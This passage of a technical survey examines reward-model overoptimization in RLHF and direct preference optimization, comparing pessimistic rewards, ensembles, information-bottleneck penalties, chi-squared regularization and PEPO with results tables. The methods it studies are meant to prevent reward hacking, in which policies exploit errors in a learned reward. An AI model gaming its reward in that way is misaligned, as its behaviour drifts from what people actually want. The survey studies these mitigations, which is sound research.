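| Ordinary reward, no KL penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
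| PET reward, with KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET reward, no KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism clearly prevented a collapse in this experiment, but it is much less clear that it raised the peak. The best PET policy's win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, despite a KL divergence about 12 times as large. With 1,000 test posts, the standard error of each win rate would be about 1.5 points. At around 10 nats, the PET reward gave a lower win rate than the ordinary one. A delay in overoptimization would produce this pattern of lower gold reward early on and similar gold reward at a much larger KL divergence, although these results are end points and not measured peaks.

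Other results in the paper favour PET more strongly. In direct comparisons with each baseline, the judge preferred PET's summaries 50.1% to 72.0% of the time. In best-of-n sampling, PET's win rate at n = 16 was 38.2%, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary reward, so its advantage appeared at a KL divergence of less than 2 nats. By n = 128, the lead had shrunk to 2.6 percentage points, and the ordinary reward had reached its highest win rate so far. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where the judge also supplied the training preferences, PET with PPO scored 98.3% and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%.

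The theory behind PET does not explain its success at 114 nats. Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-n policy chosen by the ideal PET reward performs nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the preference data cover. They trained PET against best-of-64 responses, which are at most 3.2 nats from the base policy. PPO then moved far beyond the policies that PET had been trained to score pessimistically, so it could still find errors in the reward model during a longer run.

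The KL penalty reduced PET's win rate by 4.8 points, but a small one helped WCO and UWO in Coste and colleagues' runs. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues report only one penalized PET run, which ended at 11.6 nats. A weaker penalty might have stopped the policy between 11.6 and 114 nats, with a higher win rate than at either point.

### A regularizer that acts like pessimism

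The line between a regularizer and a pessimistic reward is not sharp. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on how unusual a response looks to the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, s, that should keep only the information relevant to human preferences. The penalty, called IBL, compares s with its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the starting policy's responses:

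objective = reward − γ · √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal responses did.

Miao and colleagues show that IBL is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning. For example, suppose the estimated reward is linear, w · (s − μ), and the true weights may differ from w by any u with uᵀΣu ≤ γ². The lowest possible reward under this uncertainty is the estimated reward minus γ times the Mahalanobis distance between s and μ. Under IBL, a policy can therefore change its wording freely as long as s stays close to typical values. A KL penalty applies to every change in probability, including changes that do not affect the reward.

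Miao and colleagues' experiments also allow an indirect comparison of KL penalties and conservative ensembles. They trained policies from four language models and had GPT-4 compare the InfoRM policy with each alternative. The table gives InfoRM's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a smaller number means a stronger alternative.

| Language model | Helpfulness: single + KL | Helpfulness: WCO | Helpfulness: UWO | Harmlessness: single + KL | Harmlessness: WCO | Harmlessness: UWO |
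|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.5 | 26.3 | 33.1 | 6.5 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 51.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 | −2.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.4 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 4.7 | 36.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 28.6 | 25.3 | −8.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 |

For all four language models, conservative ensembles did better on helpfulness prompts, but worse on harmlessness prompts, than a single model with a KL penalty. The two penalties may therefore prevent different failures, which is a reason to combine them. Miao and colleagues did not compare against an ensemble with a KL penalty.

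InfoRM with IBL also beat InfoRM with a KL penalty for Llama2-7B, by 44.0 points on helpfulness and 5.8 on harmlessness. These comparisons are between final policies, so they do not show which method peaks higher. In the later benchmark by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, InfoRM peaked below plain PPO.

### What a joint sweep would have to report

A joint sweep would train a policy at every combination of several λ and β values, including λ = 0 and β = 0. Each combination would need a full gold-versus-KL curve, including its peak height, peak location and final gold reward, averaged over several seeds. The sweep would also need an unbiased estimate of KL divergence, and runs long enough either to pass the peak or to show that the KL divergence has stopped growing. Reporting the spread of the mean scores and the typical variance among ensemble members would make λ and β comparable with other experiments.

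For each λ, the experimenter could then compare the best final gold reward across all positive β with the peak gold reward of the run at β = 0. If the two values match, the KL penalty acts only as early stopping, and λ alone determines the peak height. A higher final gold reward at some positive β would show that the KL penalty improves the gold reward curve.

The closest published sweeps leave most combinations of the KL penalty weight β and the uncertainty penalty weight λ untested. Coste and colleagues varied β and λ separately and compared final gold rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues tested several values of β, but with only two scoring rules, the mean and the mean minus one standard deviation.

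## Conservative versions of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference comparisons without training a reward model, so WCO and UWO have no reward scores to combine. A developer who wants a conservative objective has to change the loss, the labels or the reference policy instead.

### The policy as its own reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023. It starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), and solves for the reward:

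r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one reward from another. This leaves

loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β ln( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Each term inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their implicit rewards is 0.1 · ln 4, or 0.14. This gap gives the observed preference a probability of 53%. Raising that to 73% requires a gap of 1, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of 22,000.

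The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. At a fixed β, this proxy reward rises exactly when the KL divergence does, so overoptimization means that gold reward falls as the KL divergence grows.

### Win rate against KL divergence

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured this decline. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, making one pass over 92,000 comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. If z is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards, the losses are

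DPO: −ln σ(z)

IPO: (z − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)

DPO always favours a larger gap. SLiC stops pushing once the gap reaches 1, and IPO also pulls larger gaps back to 1.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, and the policies' win rates replaced gold reward. With this sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between peaks would not be detectable.

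For all three losses, the final win rate rose to a peak and then declined as β fell and the policy moved further from the reference. In runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 comparisons, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. Completing the first pass over the data with a small β therefore means training for too long.

The 1-billion-parameter models had the lowest win rates, moved much further from the reference at the same β, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. IPO also kept policies closer to the reference at the same β, so the largest IPO model may have stopped before reaching its peak. Rafailov and colleagues plot the curves but don't report the peak heights as numbers, which could settle this.

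The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the data do not show which form these methods follow. Both forms equal zero at d = 0, but the starting policy already wins some comparisons, so both need an added constant to fit near the start.

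Training statistics did not help locate the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, and the loss was not a good indicator either. Penalizing length changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimization, and the length-penalized policy did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL divergences.

Newer models show the same rise and fall. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO raised the win rates of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for the first few passes over the data before they dropped significantly. The peak came later than in the Pythia runs, but the newer experiments used different data and trained only small adapter layers. Stopping at the lowest validation loss again missed the best checkpoint. In the creative-writing experiments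 of Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, policies trained with an online form of DPO also peaked and then declined.

### What the comparisons leave open

DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it does not determine their total probability. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two comparisons that rank the first two in opposite orders. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimize the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though the third response never appears in the data. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

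Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β offers little protection against overoptimization. If every response appears in only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows. At its optimum, every rejected response has zero probability, while the chosen responses need only a probability above zero. A larger β slows the approach to this optimum but does not change it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the optimum is a finite distance from the reference if the reward model's scores are finite and β is positive.

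Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simplified policy that ignores word order. DPO can make this policy less likely to generate the chosen response and more likely to repeat the one word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is not always harmful. The reference policy has usually already learned to imitate these responses, so moving away from it tends to make them less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the size of this fall, the win rate again rose and then declined. Because some of the fall accompanied improvement, a conservative method has to limit the fall without preventing it altogether.

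### A worst case over several reward models

Fisch and colleagues limit the implicit reward by bringing back an explicit reward model. They train the policy so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores:

loss = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β ln[ π(y₁)π₀(y₂) / (π(y₂)π₀(y₁)) ] )²

In distillation, finite scores give the policy a finite target. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes the loss is also optimal for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0.

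Their conservative objective is the nearest counterpart of WCO. It uses several reward models and maximizes

min over i of { E_π[rᵢ] − E_π₀[rᵢ] } − β · KL(π‖π₀)

WCO takes the lowest score separately for each response. This objective instead uses the one reward model that scores the whole policy lowest, an approach similar to AdvPO's. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes differences between the models' zero points.

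Because of the subtraction, the reference policy scores 0 on this objective. The optimal policy therefore scores at least 0, which means its average reward is no lower than the reference's under any reward model in the set. If the set contains the gold reward, the optimal policy cannot have a lower average gold reward than the reference. WCO does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with a good and a mediocre response, WCO lowered the average gold reward from 3 to 2, whereas this objective would leave the policy at the reference.

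Fisch and colleagues' method for training the policy is less secure because it relies on their theorem that the optimum is always the best policy for one of the reward models, the one whose best policy is closest to the reference as measured by KL(π₀‖π). The theorem holds if the set of reward models includes every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a finite set.

Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C equal probability. One reward model scores them 3, 1 and 1.5, and another scores them 1, 3 and 1.5. At β = 0.1, the best policy for each model almost always produces the response that model scores highest, which the other model scores 0.83 below the reference's average. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B beats the reference by 0.17 under both models, more than its KL penalty of 0.04. The true optimum is close to this mixture and is not the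 best policy for either reward model.

In practice, the training loss matches the policy to whichever reward model the policy fits best in each batch. The conservatism comes from an added penalty on KL(π₀‖π), whose weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, starting from the small PaLM 2-XS model. They used one reward model to relabel all the comparisons and later to supply the gold rewards. In the relabelled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time. To create a misleading preference for longer or shorter summaries, the researchers selected sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. The five reward models in the ensemble were trained on subsets in which the longer summary won at different rates, so they differed in how much they favoured longer summaries.

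When longer summaries won at most half of the comparisons, all the distillation methods earned more gold reward than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best. Policies trained on data that favoured short summaries often matched the ensemble members with the opposite bias. An ensemble of successive checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain, probably because the checkpoints shared most of their errors.

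Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β and used a validation set to choose among models, so these results are closer to peak heights than to scores at an arbitrary stopping point. They are reasonable evidence that distillation raises the peak when the data are biased. Without the matching KL divergences, we cannot tell whether the peak also moved.

It is less clear how much the worst-case rule contributed, because the experiment did not include a policy distilled from the average of the five reward models. Such a policy would have shown the benefit of the ensemble without pessimism. On a set of helpfulness comparisons with no added bias, the worst-case ensemble beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one model and 64.2% for DPO.

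### Uncertainty inside the loss

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted the other kind of conservative score. Let u be the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for a response. If training maximizes r − u with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ · exp((r − u)/β). Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

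loss = −ln σ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ + u⁺ − u⁻ )

where r̂ is the implicit reward. This is the nearest counterpart of UWO, with the standard deviation in place of the variance. When the ensemble is less certain about the chosen response than about the rejected one, the update is weaker. If u⁺ − u⁻ = 1, for example, the first update is σ(−1)/σ(0), or 54%, of its usual size.

The penalty does not fix the problem that Fisch and colleagues identified. If a comparison has only one label, this loss also keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows. The penalty reduces the gap for an uncertain comparison by about u⁺ − u⁻, but the gap still grows without limit.

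Houliston and colleagues were more concerned that equal uncertainties cancel, although UWO has the same property. Their preferred version multiplies the reward by exp(−u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty, and leads to

loss = −ln σ( exp(u⁺/τ) · r̂⁺ − exp(u⁻/τ) · r̂⁻ )

This version is not reliably conservative. Multiplying a reward of −1 by 0.5 raises it to −0.5, so the penalty raises the rewards of uncertain responses whenever those rewards are negative, and their sign is arbitrary because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The derivation also treats the term β ln Z(x) as negligible, although it no longer cancels unless the two uncertainties are equal. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, the loss pushes an uncertain response's probability harder than DPO would, by a factor of exp(u/τ).

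The experiments used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues from Anthropic. The uncertainties came from five GPT-2 reward models, which predicted 67% of held-out preferences correctly. In the table, each penalty is about 30% of the average implicit reward, which was the best strength for both versions across all prompts. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02.

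| Responses | Score, 500 prompts | Score, 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| DPO, uncertainty subtracted | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| DPO, reward multiplied | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Chosen responses in the data | 0.306 | −0.350 |

The multiplied version clearly scored highest among the policies, but this is weak evidence that its responses were better. The scores appear to come from the same ensemble that supplied the penalties, which makes them proxy rewards. On the most uncertain prompts, the ensemble scored the starting policy's responses above those that people had chosen, so its scores on those prompts are doubtful.

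DPO also gained only 0.025 over the starting policy, less than two standard errors, so these runs may not have optimized the policy enough to cause overoptimization. Houliston and colleagues report final scores without a gold-versus-KL curve, so their results can't distinguish a delayed peak from a higher one.

### A supervised loss that acts as an adversary

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes DPO conservative without an ensemble by adding a supervised loss. This loss is the average of −ln π(y) over responses from a baseline policy, and the chosen responses in the data can be used for this. It keeps the policy from giving those responses very low probability. In the earlier three-response example, DPO alone treats a policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% as equally good as one with 1%, 1% and 98%. With the first two responses as the baseline,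 the supervised loss is 0.69 for the first policy and 4.6 for the second.

The supervised loss also has a pessimistic interpretation. Imagine an adversary who chooses the reward r to minimize

max over π of { E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) } − E_base[r] + w · (prediction loss of r)

The adversary looks for a reward under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline. The last term, with weight w, penalizes rewards that contradict the comparisons. The maximum in the first term equals β ln Z. Writing r in terms of its optimal policy turns the baseline's average reward into β · E_base[ln(π/π₀)] + β ln Z, so the two β ln Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the adversary's objective is then

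−β · E_base[ln π] + w · (DPO loss)

The first term is the supervised loss. Minimizing the combined loss is therefore equivalent to optimizing a policy against the most pessimistic reward that still fits the data, provided that it does not matter whether the policy or the adversary chooses first. PET, the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues, is trained to minimize an objective of almost the same form. Fisch and colleagues' penalty on KL(π₀‖π) is also a supervised loss, with the reference policy's own responses as the baseline. When they added it to ordinary DPO, it brought no benefit over distillation.

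In theory, the trained policy is guaranteed to compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* points out that this guarantee requires a known baseline policy whose responses the data also cover well.

### Why a KL term is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀, while reward errors can matter far more than that on responses that the data rarely contain. Suppose the reference policy generated the training responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error on a policy's responses is then at most

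√C · (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

As in the earlier bounds for best-of-n, C is the average of π/π₀ over the policy's responses. It equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence.

A policy that produces a one-in-a-million response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, less than a quarter of the distance at which PPO peaked in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's experiments. But its C is 250,000, so its reward error can be 500 times the typical error on the training distribution. A set of 100,000 comparisons would probably not contain the response.

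Chi-squared preference optimization adds the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The steps that lead to DPO then give an implicit reward of

β · ( π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀) )

If the rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. The logarithm still dominates for responses that become less likely than under the reference, so the new term mainly restrains those that become more likely.

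With N preference comparisons, the method's shortfall against a comparison policy is at most proportional to √(C/N), where C is now the value for that policy. This bound holds only if the developer knows C when setting β; otherwise the bound is proportional to C/√N. DPO's bound depends on the largest C of any possible policy, which can be very large even when the data cover good responses well.

Chi-squared preference optimization treats a response as uncertain if the reference policy rarely produces it. This is misleading when the training responses come from another model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* demonstrates the problem with an example of three responses. The best response appeared in the data 93% of the time, but the reference policy produced it only 0.025% of the time. The chi-squared method therefore treated this response as uncertain, even though it had the most data,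 and chose a worse one. When the reference policy matched the data, the method outperformed DPO.

### An ensemble of policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization* proposes pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), which does not need to know where the responses came from. PEPO divides the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using the DPO loss with a small constant added to the implicit reward gap. It then applies worst-case scoring to the policies' implicit rewards. If all the implicit rewards have the same zero point, the optimal policy for their minimum is

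π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( min over i of ln( πᵢ(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) ) = min over i of πᵢ(y|x)

The reference policy cancels, and the resulting policy gives each response the lowest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the total is 1. If one member gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, the minimums are 20%, 30% and 10%. Rescaling turns these into 33%, 50% and 17%, so the response on which the members agree becomes the most likely.

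To sample from this policy exactly, a developer draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, this accepts 60% of draws. In the language-model experiments, the acceptance rate fell toward zero as the members trained longer. The large-scale tests of PEPO therefore used the minimum for each token separately, which is faster and even more pessimistic.

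The proven bound on PEPO's shortfall is proportional to √(C/N) and doesn't require knowing C in advance, but it also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. The proof needs enough members for at least one to be pessimistic about every pair of responses. With one prompt, 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, the formula requires 32 members. In a simulation with 20 responses, three members worked best, and the language-model experiments used two to four, so the guarantee does not directly explain the experimental results.

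Those experiments trained models on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between responses from many language models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged their answers to 805 prompts against the starting policy's. DPO's win rate peaked and fell, while PEPO's win rate, with three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, rose and then levelled off. For two of the models, adding more members lowered the win rate because each member had less data.

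The win rates are plotted against passes over the data instead of KL divergence, which may make PEPO's curve look more stable than it is. Each of PEPO's L members sees only 1/L of the comparisons in a pass, so with the same batch size it makes 1/L as many updates as DPO. With three members, six passes of PEPO involve as many updates per member as two passes of DPO. Part of PEPO's plateau could therefore be due to delayed overoptimization.

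A comparison of each method's best pass avoids this problem, because it estimates the height of the peak:

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is larger than sampling noise in the prompts would usually produce. But each result comes from one training seed, and PEPO's developers ran the comparison on data that violate the assumptions of both competing methods. They gave the supervised loss a weight of only 0.005 and applied it to both chosen and rejected responses. Using a different weight, or applying the loss only to chosen responses, might have narrowed the gap.

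None of these studies compares the mean, WCO and UWO side by side for a direct preference method. The closest is a variant of PEPO that replaces the minimum with the mean of the members' probabilities minus η times their standard deviation. Its theoretical guarantee requires η = √(L − 1), which makes the result no higher than the minimum, but η = 0.1, which is much closer to plain averaging, worked better in practice. With η = 0.1 and the rule applied to whole responses, the Llama policy had a higher win rate after one pass than with the token-level minimum. Because the two versions differ both in the rule and in whether it applies to tokens or whole responses, it is unclear which change helped.
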